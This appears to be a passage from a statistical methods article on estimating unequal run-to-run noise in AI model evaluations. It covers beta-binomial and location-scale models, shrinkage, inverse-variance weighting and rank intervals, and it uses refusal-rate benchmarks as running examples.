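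If the noise is normal, the estimated standard deviation falls within the range in the table 95% of the time. The range is given as a multiple of the true standard deviation. The last column shows the approximate weight that partial pooling gives each estimate, τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the true spread of the log standard deviations, here 0.3, and s is the sampling error of the estimate on the log scale.

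| Noise level of | Runs | Degrees of freedom | Estimate as a multiple of the truth | Weight on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 600 | 400 | 0.93 to 1.07 | 99% |
| One item | 30 | 20 | 0.69 to 1.31 | 77% |
| One cell | 3 | 2 | 0.16 to 1.92 | 18% |

An analyst can therefore estimate from the data how noisy each model is precisely and how noisy each item is reasonably well, but can learn almost nothing about the noise in a single cell, so the noise equation above has effects for models and items but not for cells. An analyst can add a cell effect with its own spread, and 2,000 cells may well be enough to detect that spread, but not to identify which cells are noisy.

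Running each item five times instead of three takes 67% more runs and doubles the degrees of freedom for each model and each item. Spending the same money on new items would raise a model's degrees of freedom to about 667 but leave each item's at 20.

These counts are optimistic if the analyst simply averages a model's cell variances, because the noisiest items dominate the average. With τ_h at 0.5, the 400 degrees of freedom are equivalent to only about 147. The location-scale model recovers most of the loss by adjusting for each item's noise level first, provided that model and item effects multiply.

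The other problem is that real scores are often far from normally distributed. In the coding study by Zhou and colleagues, about four fifths of the cells showed no variation. Benchmarks that score replies as 0, 0.5 or 1 will also have many such cells. If an item's runs agree within every cell, the normal likelihood grows without limit as that item's σ approaches zero, and only the prior keeps the estimate above zero. For a three-level scale, modeling the probabilities of the three grades directly is safer, because they determine both the average and the variance.

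Some evidence from outside AI suggests that partial pooling estimates individual noise levels better than separate calculations do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intraindividual means and variances from ecological momentary assessment data*, compared the two approaches on the kind of repeated self-reports that Hedeker studied. According to *Data analysis for behavioral medicine*, a special-issue introduction that discusses the study, the location-scale estimates of each person's mean and variance were consistently more accurate.

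### Why one run per cell is not enough

With one run per cell, no degrees of freedom remain to estimate run-to-run noise separately from the interaction cᵢⱼ. The difference between a score and the value predicted from the model and item effects is the sum of the two. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares language models from several providers scoring the same texts, has this design, so its residual mixes random noise with systematic differences in how particular models interpret particular texts.

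Software can still fit a location-scale model to such data, but the noise effects will mean something different. Suppose one AI model gives the same answer every time but finds different items difficult than the other AI models do. It will have large residuals, so its fitted gⱼ will indicate high noise. This may do little harm for the new-items question, since an AI model with an unusual pattern of successes is harder to predict on other items. For the fixed-benchmark question, the error bar will be wrong because this AI model has no run-to-run noise.

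Repeating even some of the cells is better than assuming that there are no interactions, which would make the residual all noise. There is little reason to believe this for refusal data, because models differ in what they refuse.

### A posterior for every prompt

The simplest Bayesian method for yes/no scores, used by Longjohn and colleagues, estimates the success probability for each prompt separately. If the prior for a prompt's refusal probability is Beta(α₀, β₀) and the model refuses in r of n runs, the posterior is Beta(α₀ + r, β₀ + n − r). This posterior is narrow when the model refuses in nearly all or nearly none of the runs and wide when it refuses in about half, so it accounts for the unequal noise without a noise equation.

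Longjohn and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o mini and 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, with the prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favors probabilities close to 0 or 1. When the model always chose the most probable next word, it refused 98 of the 100 prompts. They then ran each prompt up to 50 times with random sampling. The most likely number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, and at least one prompt had a very low refusal probability. A single deterministic pass cannot show which of the 98 refused prompts the model would sometimes answer.

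Posteriors like these can also guide the choice of further runs. Longjohn and colleagues tried choosing each new run to reduce the uncertainty about the number of prompts above the threshold. This reduced the number of runs needed to compare two models' answers to 80 ordinary prompts, but it gave no clear advantage for refusals, where most of the prompts looked alike. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents similar software, optstop, which uses partial pooling and stops testing an item or group of items once its interval is narrow enough.

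Using a separate prior for each prompt can produce a large error in the estimated benchmark score. If a model refuses all 100 prompts in all ten runs, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives each refusal probability a posterior average of 10.5/11, or 95.5%. The prior lowers every estimate, so averaging over the 100 prompts narrows the interval without reducing the error. The 95% interval for the benchmark score runs from about 94.3% to 96.6%, which excludes the observed score of 100%.

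Suppose a second model also refuses everything, but the evaluator ran it 50 times per prompt. Its posterior average is 99.0%, and the calculation gives a probability of more than 99.99% that it is the safer of the two. This ranking is clearly overconfident, because neither model ever complied with a request and the whole difference comes from the prior and the unequal number of runs.

Partial pooling largely prevents the problem, because the analyst estimates the distribution of refusal probabilities from all the prompts together. If nearly every prompt gets nothing but refusals, the estimated distribution will be concentrated close to 1. Longjohn and colleagues themselves suggest such hierarchical models as a next step. A common version gives the success probability in a cell as

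log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = aⱼ + bᵢ,

where aⱼ is now the model's ability (or, for refusals, its tendency to refuse) and bᵢ is again how easy the item is. The number of successes in n runs then has a binomial distribution with probability pᵢⱼ.

### The beta-binomial model and the meaning of kappa

The binomial model above assumes that ability and difficulty determine the probability in every cell exactly. The *beta-binomial model* relaxes this. Each cell has its own success probability qᵢⱼ, which follows a beta distribution with mean pᵢⱼ and parameters κpᵢⱼ and κ(1 − pᵢⱼ). If κ (kappa) is large, the cell probabilities stay close to the fitted values. If κ is small, they spread out towards 0 and 1. The variance of the number of successes is

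n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)].

With five runs and p = 0.5, the binomial variance is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. With κ = 1, the bracket equals 1 + 4/2 = 3, so the variance rises to 3.75. Raising κ to 9 reduces the variance to 1.75, and raising it to 99 reduces it to 1.30, close to the binomial value. Under the binomial model, 6% of cells would have either zero or five successes, compared with 49% under the beta-binomial model with κ = 1.

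*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026) expresses the same parameter as the correlation between two runs of the same item, ρ = 1/(κ + 1). The bracket is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. At κ = 1, five runs give as much information about the average pᵢⱼ as 1.7 independent runs.

Such small values of κ are not unusual. Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. On the more balanced of their two datasets, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which corresponds to κ between about 1 and 0.08. They calculated these figures among items with the same correct verdict and did not fit a difficulty for each item, so differences in difficulty account for part of the correlation. Including an item effect like bᵢ would therefore give larger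 values of κ. But the models' own ratings of item difficulty did not explain much of the correlation, removing at most 35% of the extra variance.

The beta distribution describes differences between cells, so κ does not measure how erratic a model is. Within a cell, the runs are independent with probability qᵢⱼ, and their average variance is p(1 − p) × κ/(κ + 1). At κ = 1 and p = 0.5, this is 0.125, half the binomial value of 0.25. A smaller κ therefore means that runs of the same cell agree more often.

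A model might always refuse requests about weapons and never refuse requests for copyrighted text, while the other models refuse both equally often. Based on ability and difficulty alone, its refusal probability would be 0.5 for every request. But its counts are all 0 or 5, and only a κ close to zero fits them. The model has no run-to-run noise, so the low κ reflects a lasting interaction between model and item that the equation for pᵢⱼ leaves out.

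The standard error depends on whether the extra variation is lasting or changes between runs. With 100 items, five runs each, p = 0.5 throughout and κ = 1, the standard error for the fixed-benchmark question is 1.6 points if the departures from the fitted probabilities are lasting. An ordinary binomial calculation with p = 0.5 everywhere would give 2.2 points. If each cell's probability instead changed from one batch of five runs to the next, the standard error would be 3.9 points. It is also 3.9 points for the new-items question, because other items would bring other interactions. If the departures are lasting, treating all overdispersion as run-to-run noise therefore makes fixed-benchmark intervals more than twice as wide as they should be.

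The analyst cannot tell which case applies from one batch of runs per cell, but can find out by testing the same items again on another day, since only lasting departures will recur in the same cells. It also helps to improve the equation for pᵢⱼ, for instance by giving each model a separate ability for each category of harm. If κ rises sharply with this change, much of the overdispersion came from models' abilities differing between categories.

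The analyst can also add the interaction cᵢⱼ to the equation for the log odds and keep the binomial distribution. With a single batch of runs, this fits the data in almost the same way as the beta-binomial model, since both spread the cell probabilities around the values predicted from ability and difficulty. But the interaction gives an estimate for every cell, and the analyst can average these to get the tested model's score on these exact items. Analysts often summarise the beta-binomial model by the fitted pᵢⱼ, and the average of these values leaves out the tested model's lasting peculiarities on particular items.

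Estimating κ requires at least two runs per cell. With one run, the bracket equals 1 whatever κ is, so the data follow the same distribution as under a binomial model. An analyst who also wants to estimate a judge's error rates from its repeated labels, without knowing the correct ones, needs more labels per item. Zhang and Martinez prove that four can leave two different sets of parameters that fit equally well, and that five are enough in nearly all cases.

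### Noise that affects a whole run

Both the location-scale equations and the beta-binomial model treat the noise in different cells as independent, so it averages out as the number of items grows. A disturbance that affects all the items in a run at once behaves differently. A provider might have a bad hour, or the judge might apply a stricter standard throughout one batch. For graded scores, the analyst can add a term dⱼᵣ for model j in run r, with variance σ_d². For the fixed-benchmark question, the variance of the model's average score becomes

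E[vᵢ]/(N × R) + σ_d²/R.

The second term does not contain N, so adding items does not reduce it. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items with an average within-cell variance of 0.04. Independent noise then gives the score of a complete pass a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the shared disturbance also has a standard deviation of 1 point, the total is 1.4 points. With 4,000 items, the independent part falls to 0.3 points, but the total is still just over 1 point.

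Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, prove a general version of this result. They split the error of a score into ordinary sampling error and the effect of a hidden factor common to all the items, and their bound on the total error has a separate term for the hidden factor. In one of their illustrations, the success probability varies around one half with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 2,000 items, the sampling error is only 1.1 percentage points, so an analyst who assumed independence would understate the total error by a factor of more than four. Their hidden factor is knowledge shared between the subjects of the MMLU test, but the mathematics applies equally to a disturbance that affects all the items in a run.

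Lin and colleagues also show that the shared term cancels in any comparison whose weights add up to zero, such as the average of some items minus the average of all the items. An analyst therefore cannot detect a bad run by comparing the two halves of the benchmark within that run, because both halves moved together. The analyst can detect the shared disturbance by looking across runs and seeing the two halves rise and fall together. When two AI models are compared, the disturbance cancels only if it affected both equally, as a strict judge might. An outage at only one model's provider adds to the uncertainty of the difference.

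There is always little data for estimating σ_d. Five passes give only four degrees of freedom per model, however many items there are, so pooling across models is almost essential. The small repeat effects in *ReasonBENCH* suggest that σ_d is often small, but it matters most in large benchmarks, where averaging over many items removes nearly all the independent noise.

### Priors and fitting

A Bayesian analysis needs priors for the noise parameters, and the analyst can base them on the scale of the scores. A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. A normal prior for γ with mean log 0.10 and standard deviation 0.7 fits this limit fairly well, because it puts 95% of the probability on typical noise levels between 0.025 and 0.39. For τ_g and τ_h, the analyst might use the positive half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. This prior is highest at zero,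 so it favors the constant-variance model unless there is evidence against it, but it still allows noise to differ several-fold between models.

The prior matters much more for τ_g than for τ_h, since an evaluation may contain 200 items but only 10 models. With four models it would matter a great deal, and the analyst should repeat the analysis with a wider and a narrower prior to see whether the ranking probabilities change.

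The prior for κ also needs to be chosen carefully. Zhang and Martinez use a Beta(2, 2) prior for ρ, which puts 95% of the probability on values of κ between about 0.1 and 9.6. That range suits their data, but if the runs in an evaluation fit the binomial model well, the true κ may be 100 or more. The same prior would then bias the analysis towards finding overdispersion that isn't there, particularly with few cells.

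Longjohn and colleagues can write an exact formula for their posterior, but there is none for a location-scale model of the 10-model evaluation, which has about 2,400 unknowns, mostly interactions. Analysts use *Markov chain Monte Carlo* instead. The computer starts with one set of values for all the unknowns and repeatedly moves to a new set, following a rule that makes it visit each region of possible values in proportion to its posterior probability. Each set it visits is a posterior draw. After a few thousand draws, the share with some property estimates the probability of that property.

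The method can fail without obvious signs, so analysts run several chains from different starting points and check whether they agree. The usual measure, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be very close to 1. Zhang and Martinez ran four chains of 2,000 iterations in Stan, a widely used program, and repeated a fit with 6,000 if it did not meet their criteria. Of 182 fits, 181 passed, 14 of them only after the longer run. They discarded the remaining fit, which had an R-hat of 1.45. Noise parameters often cause such failures, because a τ close to zero forces all the effects it governs into a very narrow region that is hard for the chain to explore.

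### Checking the predicted variances

When the chains agree, the computer has found the posterior, but the noise equation may still describe the data poorly. To test the equation, the analyst can simulate a complete new evaluation from each posterior draw, with the same number of runs as the real one, and compare the variances of the simulated cells with those of the real cells.

With three runs per cell, plotting each cell's observed variance against its predicted variance is nearly useless, because an observed variance can easily be a fortieth of the true one or almost four times as large. It is better to sort the 2,000 cells by predicted variance, divide them into ten groups of 200 and compare each group's average observed and predicted variances. Each group has 400 degrees of freedom, so its average observed variance should be within about 14% of the prediction if the noise is normal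 and the cells in the group have similar variances. If the quiet groups vary less than predicted and the noisy groups more, the model has pooled the noise levels too strongly.

The share of cells with no variation is an equally good test. A normal model predicts that no cell will have three identical scores, so it fails on a benchmark where most cells do. For yes/no data, the analyst can compare the predicted and observed numbers of cells with zero, one, two and more successes. To find shared disturbances, the analyst can compare the predicted and observed variance of complete passes.

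Cross-validation is another check, in which the analyst fits the model to part of the data and scores its predictions for the rest. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimating Effect Sizes in Educational Research* (2025) does this with test scores from pupils in 62 classes. In its model, both the average and the residual standard deviation can differ between classes, and it recommends cross-validation to check the effect of dropping the class differences in noise. In an AI evaluation, the analyst should leave out single runs to test predictions for the same items, and whole items to test predictions for new ones.

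### From posterior draws to ranks

Each posterior draw contains a value for every unknown, and so gives a score for every model. For the fixed-benchmark question, the score of model j in a draw is the average of mᵢⱼ over the items, including the interactions. For the new-items question, it is α + aⱼ, the expected score over all items of the same kind, which excludes the interactions on these particular items. With yes/no data, the analyst instead simulates new items from the fitted distributions and averages the resulting probabilities.

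The probability that A is better than B is the share of draws in which A has the higher score. The analyst must compare the scores within each draw because two models' scores are often correlated through shared items, and comparing their separate intervals would ignore this. To get ranks, the analyst sorts the models in every draw and records their places. A 90% rank interval leaves out at most 5% of the draws at each end.

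Applied to the earlier example of four models with 25 passes each and known noise levels, this gives the following intervals:

| Model | Average score | 90% rank interval, correct noise levels | 90% rank interval, one variance for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (quiet) | 90.0 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B (quiet) | 88.8 | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| C (noisy) | 85.8 | 2–4 | 2–3 |
| D (noisy) | 81.8 | 3–4 | 4 |

The constant-variance model is again too sure about the order of C and D and not sure enough about A and B.

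Because the noise levels are unknown, a model's σ varies between draws, which gives its score a posterior with heavier tails than a normal curve. With five passes, a flat prior on the score and the standard vague prior on the noise, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. With 25 passes, it extends 2.06. Partial pooling reduces this widening by using information from the other models. An analyst who estimates each variance once and then treats it as known leaves out this widening, which makes the ranking overconfident again. Using such estimates as weights brings further risks.

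## What mathematics says about weights, shrinkage and ranks

If every model has the same number of runs on every item and the analyst ranks the models by their plain average scores, the choice of noise model cannot change the order, only how certain it looks. The runs in a cell all have the same variance, so their plain average is the best estimate of the cell's expected score, whatever that variance is. With flat priors, the posterior for a model's score is therefore centred on its plain average, and a larger noise estimate widens the posterior without moving its centre. In the earlier example with two quiet and two noisy models, the order was A, B, C, D under both noise models.

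Noise estimates affect the order once the analyst uses them to adjust the scores, either by partial pooling or by giving noisy items less weight.

### Partial pooling can reverse two models

Suppose the true scores in a group of models average 70 with a standard deviation of 5. A noisy model, with a standard error of 5, scores 80. A quiet model, with a standard error of 1, scores 78. For a model with score y and standard error s, in a group with average μ and spread τ, partial pooling estimates the true score as

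μ + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (y − μ).

The noisy model keeps 25/(25 + 25), or half, of its 10-point lead over the group average, so its score drops to 75. The quiet model keeps 25/(25 + 1), or 96%, of its 8-point lead, so its score drops only to 77.7 and is now the higher of the two. On the raw scores, with flat priors, the noisy model had a 65% chance of being the better model, but after pooling, the quiet model has a 77% chance.

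Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*. True scores near 80 are rare in this group, and a noisy model can reach 80 by luck more easily than a less noisy one. Assuming constant variance ignores this difference. If both models are given the average variance, 13, their scores shrink in the same proportion, to 76.6 and 75.3, and keep their original order.

A developer could fairly object that, with shrinkage, its model's score depends on which other models the evaluator included. Shrinkage lowers the average squared error over the group, but it makes the estimate worse for a truly exceptional model with a noisy score. The case for shrinkage depends on the other models being informative about the developer's model, which is doubtful if the group mixes frontier models with small, old ones.

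Models can also be ranked by their probability of belonging to the top of the group, rather than by their shrunken scores. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, prove that both methods give the same ranking when the noise is equal. With unequal noise, the rankings can disagree, as the noisy and quiet models above show.

| Measure | Noisy model (scored 80) | Quiet model (scored 78) |
|---|---|---|
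| Shrunken score | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Probability that the true score is above 70 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Probability that it is above 76.4 (top 10% of the group) | 35% | 90% |
| Probability that it is above 80 (top 2%) | 8% | 1% |

The less noisy model is the better choice for a buyer who wants to avoid a below-average model, but the noisier one is more likely to be outstanding. Gu and Koenker give an example in which ranking by the wrong probability misses many of the best units. In their example, 85% of the units have a true value of −1, 10% have 0.5 and 5% have 5, and the noise varies widely between units. The task is to pick out the best 5%, and at most 10% of the picks may be wrong. Ranking by the probability of belonging to the best 5% finds 69% of them. Ranking by the probability that the value is above zero finds only 39%, because it favors units with little noise whose values are only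 slightly positive. Similarly, ranking AI models by their probability of beating a fixed safety baseline is a poor way to find the safest.

No ranking rule does well when the noise is large. In another of Gu and Koenker's calculations, the noise variance is the same for all units and equal to the variance of the true values. An analyst who picks the apparent top 10% will then be wrong about slightly more than half of the picks, even if they know the exact distribution of true values. If the variance of the true values is five times that of the noise, about 30% of the picks are still wrong.

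### Weighting items by inverse variance

Researchers who combine several studies of one quantity often weight each study by the inverse of its variance. If all the studies measure the same thing, this gives the most precise unbiased weighted average. A model's expected score differs between benchmark items, so weighting the items this way changes what the average measures.

Suppose a model complies with 90 harmful prompts 1% of the time and with ten others 50% of the time. Its plain average compliance rate is 5.9%. The variance of one run is 0.0099 on each of the 90 prompts and 0.25 on each of the other ten. Inverse-variance weighting therefore gives each of the 90 prompts about 25 times as much weight as each of the other ten. Those ten prompts together get 0.4% of the total weight, and the weighted average compliance rate is about 1.2%.

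The weighted average looks more precise because its standard error with one run per prompt is 1.0 points, compared with 1.8 for the plain average. But it is 4.7 points below the model's actual compliance rate on the benchmark, and more runs would not close that gap. Suppose a second model complies with every prompt 3% of the time, so both of its averages are 3%. It is safer than the first model by the plain average, but the weighted average reverses that order.

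Prompts on which the model behaves consistently get more weight, even if it is consistently unsafe. When the first model complies with the ten dangerous prompts 50% of the time, its inconsistency gives those prompts little weight, and the weighted average is only 1.2%. If it complied with them 99% of the time, all 100 prompts would have the same variance and the weighted average would rise to 10.8%.

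Weighting whole benchmarks this way has a similar effect. On the Stanford safety leaderboard described earlier, HarmBench accounts for most of the spread between models. If the benchmarks had equal numbers of items, one on which a model scores 0.98 would get about 13 times the weight of one on which it scores 0.5. The ranking would then depend mainly on the benchmarks that barely separate the models.

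An analyst can apply such weights without meaning to. A location-scale model that leaves out the interaction between AI model and item treats one AI model's lead over another as the same on every item. Under that assumption, fitting the model weights items by inverse variance, so an item with a within-cell standard deviation of 0.05 gets 36 times the weight of an item with 0.30. If the statistical model includes interactions with standard deviation ω, an item's weight is instead proportional to 1/(ω² + σ²/R), where σ is the item's within-cell standard deviation and R is the number of runs. With ω at 0.2 and five runs, the ratio falls from 36 to 1.4.

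An analyst can model unequal noise without weighting items this way. The benchmark score can remain the plain average over items, and the variances then affect only its error bar, as in the earlier posterior calculation for the fixed-benchmark question. Partial pooling still moves the estimates for noisy cells a little. In the example with ω at 0.2, a noisy cell keeps 69% of its deviation from the value that the model and item effects predict, and a quiet cell keeps 99%.

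### Variances estimated from a few runs

Weights and shrinkage become less reliable when the analyst estimates the variances from a few runs and then treats the estimates as exact. Gu and Koenker note that if T runs of a cell are normally distributed, their sample variance follows a gamma distribution with shape (T − 1)/2. With three runs the shape is 1, so the sample variance is the true variance σ² times an exponential random variable with mean 1. The exponential density is highest at zero, so the integral for the expected inverse, ∫ e⁻ˣ/x dx, diverges there, and the expected inverse-variance weight is infinite.

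A few cells whose runs happen to agree closely will dominate the average. With three runs, a cell has a 10% chance of getting more than ten times its correct weight and a 1% chance of getting more than 100 times. In a benchmark of 200 items, about two would exceed 100 times their correct weight, and together they could outweigh all the others. With five runs, the expected weight is finite but twice the correct weight.

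Yes/no scores are worse, because a cell with identical outcomes has a sample variance of zero and gets infinite weight. In the coding study by Zhou and colleagues, about four fifths of the cells had identical outcomes. An analyst might avoid infinite weights by setting a minimum variance, but the minimum then determines the result. A cell with five runs split three to two has a sample variance of 0.3, so a cell with identical outcomes gets 300 times its weight if the minimum is 0.001 and 30 times if it is 0.01.

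Estimated weights can also bias the score when all the items are equally hard. Suppose a model complies with every prompt 10% of the time and the evaluator runs each prompt five times. To avoid variance estimates of zero, the analyst adds half a success and half a failure to each prompt's results before calculating the variance. Prompts that show less compliance by chance then tend to get lower estimated variances, and so more weight. Those with no compliance, 59% of the total, get about 2.5 times the weight of those with one compliance. Over many prompts, the weighted average of the observed rates is 5.0%, half the true rate. Weights based on the true variances would cause no bias here, because those variances are equal.

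Pooling the variances across cells solves most of these problems if the analyst counts the degrees of freedom correctly. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed in 1948 how pooling can fail. In their problem, many cells have different averages but share one noise variance σ², and each cell has only a few runs. Maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable, estimates σ² as the average squared distance of the runs from their own cell's average. *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008) explains that with k runs per cell, this estimate converges to (1 − 1/k)σ² as the number of cells grows. With two runs per cell, it converges to half the true variance, so adding cells does not remove the bias.

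This happens because each cell's average is an estimate that lies closer to that cell's runs than the true expected score does, which makes the runs look less variable than they are. Each new cell adds another unknown average, so adding cells does not remove the error. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) attributes the problem to the model rather than to maximum likelihood, arguing that a model is badly defined if its number of unknowns grows with the data. Under either explanation, multiplying the estimate by k/(k − 1) corrects the error here.

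The table shows the size of the error for normal noise. The coverage figures are for a nominal 95% interval on the fixed-benchmark question, with many cells. The last column is for an analyst who uses each cell's own corrected variance as a weight.

| Runs per cell | Uncorrected pooled variance, as a share of the true one | Coverage of the resulting interval | Expected weight of a single cell, as a multiple of the correct one |
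|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 83% | infinite |
| 3 | 67% | 89% | infinite |
| 5 | 80% | 92% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 1.3 |

An analyst makes the same error with yes/no scores by putting each cell's observed rate into p(1 − p). With five runs, this gives 80% of the true variance on average. Zhou and colleagues' adjustment for the number of runs corrects the error.

A Bayesian analysis avoids the error if it averages over all plausible values of the cell averages, as an analysis using posterior draws does. An analyst who reports only the most probable combination of values can still make the error. *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* describes a related solution in which Ghosh treated the cell averages as draws from an unknown distribution. Partial pooling makes the same assumption, usually with a normal distribution.

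If the variances differ between cells, the analyst can pool them partially. In a simplified version of a formula in Gu and Koenker, the estimate for a cell with sample variance S is

[ν₀σ₀² + (T − 1)S]/(ν₀ + T − 1),

where σ₀² is a typical variance and ν₀ is the number of degrees of freedom that the prior is worth. Suppose σ₀² is 0.04, ν₀ is 6 and each cell has three runs. A cell with no variation gets an estimate of 0.03, and a cell with a sample variance of 0.12 gets 0.06. The ratio of their weights is then two to one instead of infinite.

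### When noisier models are also less safe

The usual shrinkage formula also assumes that a model's noise level is unrelated to its true score. Success rates violate this assumption because their variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the true rate. Most models refuse most harmful requests, so a model with a lower refusal rate is usually noisier. Similarly, requests with more compliance were less stable in Larsen's study.

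Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studied what happens when this assumption fails, using estimates of economic mobility for US census tracts (areas of about 4,000 people). Tracts where few children grow up in low-income families have noisy estimates, but they also tend to be wealthier and to offer those children better prospects. The usual method pulls all estimates towards one overall average and pulls the noisy ones hardest, so it underestimates many of the best tracts. For a few of the 15 mobility measures, choosing tracts by their shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing them by the raw ones.

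For refusal rates, the error would go in the unsafe direction. Suppose half the models in a group are noisy, with standard errors of 4 points and true refusal rates that average 80%. The other half are quiet, with standard errors of 2 points and true rates that average 90%. Within each half, the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. A noisy model and a quiet model both score 82%.

The usual method uses one average for all models, 85%, and a spread of 6.4 points. It raises the noisy model's score to 82.8% and the quiet model's to 82.3%, so the noisy model ranks higher. Shrinking each model's score towards the average for its own noise level gives 81.0% for the noisy model and 83.6% for the quiet one. The usual method ranks the less safe model first because it pulls the noisy model's score towards an average that includes much safer models.

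Chen's solution extends the second calculation to noise levels that vary continuously. The analyst estimates how the average and spread of the true scores change with the standard error, then shrinks each unit's estimate towards the average for units with similar standard errors. In simulations based on the mobility data, Chen's method achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error for all 15 measures. The usual method achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% for some measures. In a test of choosing high-mobility tracts in Seattle, the median gain of Chen's method over the usual method was 3.2 times the usual method's own gain over the raw estimates.

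An evaluation of 10 or 20 models has too few points to estimate such a curve across models, although hundreds of items might be enough to estimate one across items. The method also treats the standard errors as known, which Chen justifies by assuming large samples. For yes/no scores, pooling the log odds of success is simpler, as in the binomial model described earlier. That model calculates the noise from each success probability, so it needs no separate standard error. For graded scores, the correlated effects that Brunton-Smith and colleagues used for interviewers serve the same purpose.

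Chen warns that modelling the score and the noise variance jointly may not be enough, because the standard error also depends on the sample size, which may be related to the true score. Running every model the same number of times removes this problem, but it could return if evaluators run suspicious models more often or stop testing once a model looks safe.

The assumed link between noise and ability can also determine whether shrinkage changes the order at all. One of Gu and Koenker's examples uses a standard prior in which the expected spread of a unit's true score is proportional to its noise. This shrinks every unit by the same proportion, whatever its sample variance. With the nine runs in their example, scores of 80 and 78 in a group averaging 70 would become 79.0 and 77.2, so they would not switch order as they did in the earlier example. Analysts often choose this prior because it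 simplifies the calculations, but it is hard to see why noisier AI models should also differ more in their true safety.

### Score intervals are not rank intervals

Even correct score intervals do not show which ranks are plausible. Suppose two models score 3 points apart, with independent errors and a standard error of 1 point each. Their 95% intervals overlap, since each extends almost 2 points to either side. But the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors and significant at the 5% level. If the models answered the same items and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap is 3 standard errors.

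Mogstad, Romano and colleagues therefore start from the differences between units in their 2020 paper, *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*. To find the plausible ranks of one unit, they build an interval for its difference from each of the others, and make the intervals wide enough that all of them are correct together 95% of the time. They then count how many units are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. They illustrate this with mobility estimates for five US commuting zones, which are local labour markets.

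| Zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

Linton is clearly better than Trenton and Albany is clearly worse, so Trenton can be anywhere from second to fourth. Albany's score is the most precise of the five, but its rank is uncertain because Jordan's score is so noisy that Jordan might truly rank below it. In a safety ranking, one model with a noisy score can also widen the rank intervals of nearby models with precise scores. An analyst who understates that noise would make the intervals too narrow for those models as well as for the noisy one.

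*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software for these calculations. The software divides each difference between two scores by its standard error, allowing for correlation between the scores, and then simulates how large the biggest of these ratios would be by chance. The method therefore works with unequal noise if the analyst supplies good estimates of the variances and correlations. The theory assumes samples large enough to provide those estimates, and five complete passes through a benchmark may not be enough.

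The gap needed to tell models apart also grows with the number of comparisons. With ten models and equal, independent noise, a gap must exceed about 2.0 standard errors to separate one pair chosen in advance. A developer who wants to rank its own model against the other nine needs a gap above about 2.7 standard errors, and a reader of the whole leaderboard needs gaps above about 3.2 for all ten rank intervals to be correct together. Mogstad and colleagues also construct a set of all the units that could be among the best few. In the example, only Linton could be first, but four of the five zones could be in the top two.

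Long rankings can be almost uninformative. A housing programme in Seattle helped families move to tracts whose mobility estimates were in the top third. BFI's *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2022), which summarises research by Mogstad and colleagues, reports that all but two of the 397 tracts could plausibly belong to the top third. But the researchers found that the top and bottom places in an international ranking of school systems were fairly certain.

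The simplest form of this method, which treats the noise levels as known, gives 95% rank intervals of 1–3 for A and B, 1–4 for C and 3–4 for D in the earlier four-model example. The constant-variance model gives the same intervals because no gap is close enough to the threshold of 2.35 standard errors for the noise estimate to matter. If D had scored one point lower, however, the constant-variance model would have put the gap between C and D at 2.45 standard errors and ranked C above D. The correct figure is 1.8, which is too small to determine their order.

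These intervals are wider than the earlier ones from posterior draws, partly because their coverage level is 95% instead of 90%, and partly because they must remain valid even when models are almost tied. Simpler methods can fail in that case. Mogstad and colleagues show that the ordinary bootstrap, which recalculates the ranks from resampled data, does not guarantee correct coverage when there are more than two units. The OECD has used such a method to report ranges of ranks for countries in its PISA school tests.

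An example with 100 equally noisy models shows why the bootstrap fails. Their true scores are almost identical, but one model is slightly better than the rest. Its observed rank could be anything from 1 to 100. Resampling scatters its score around the observed value, so if noise lowered that value, the model will also rank low in most of the resamples. By a rough calculation, a 95% interval from the resampled ranks would include first place only about one time in ten.

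Posterior draws with flat priors have the same fault, because they also scatter around the observed scores. Partial pooling of the models' abilities gives some protection. If the models are nearly tied, the analysis will estimate a small spread between them and shrink their scores together, which makes the ranks vary much more between draws. An analyst who models the noise perfectly but keeps flat priors on the scores would not get this protection.

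In their July 2026 study, Neuhof and Benjamini apply the difference-based method to language models. They got much wider rank intervals on MMLU when they treated its 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects. Their paired t-tests estimate a separate variance for each pair of models from the 57 differences between the two models' subject scores, so unequal noise between models needs no extra equation. With 57 differences, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 9%, so a varying-variance model would add little. It would help more when an evaluation has only a few independent units, such as five complete passes or a handful of harm categories.

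Neuhof and Benjamini also treated the 100 prompt wordings as the sample and kept the subjects fixed. The ranks were then nearly as distinct as when every answer counted as a separate unit. Using only 57 of the wordings made little difference, which suggests that on this benchmark, differences between subjects matter more than differences in wording.

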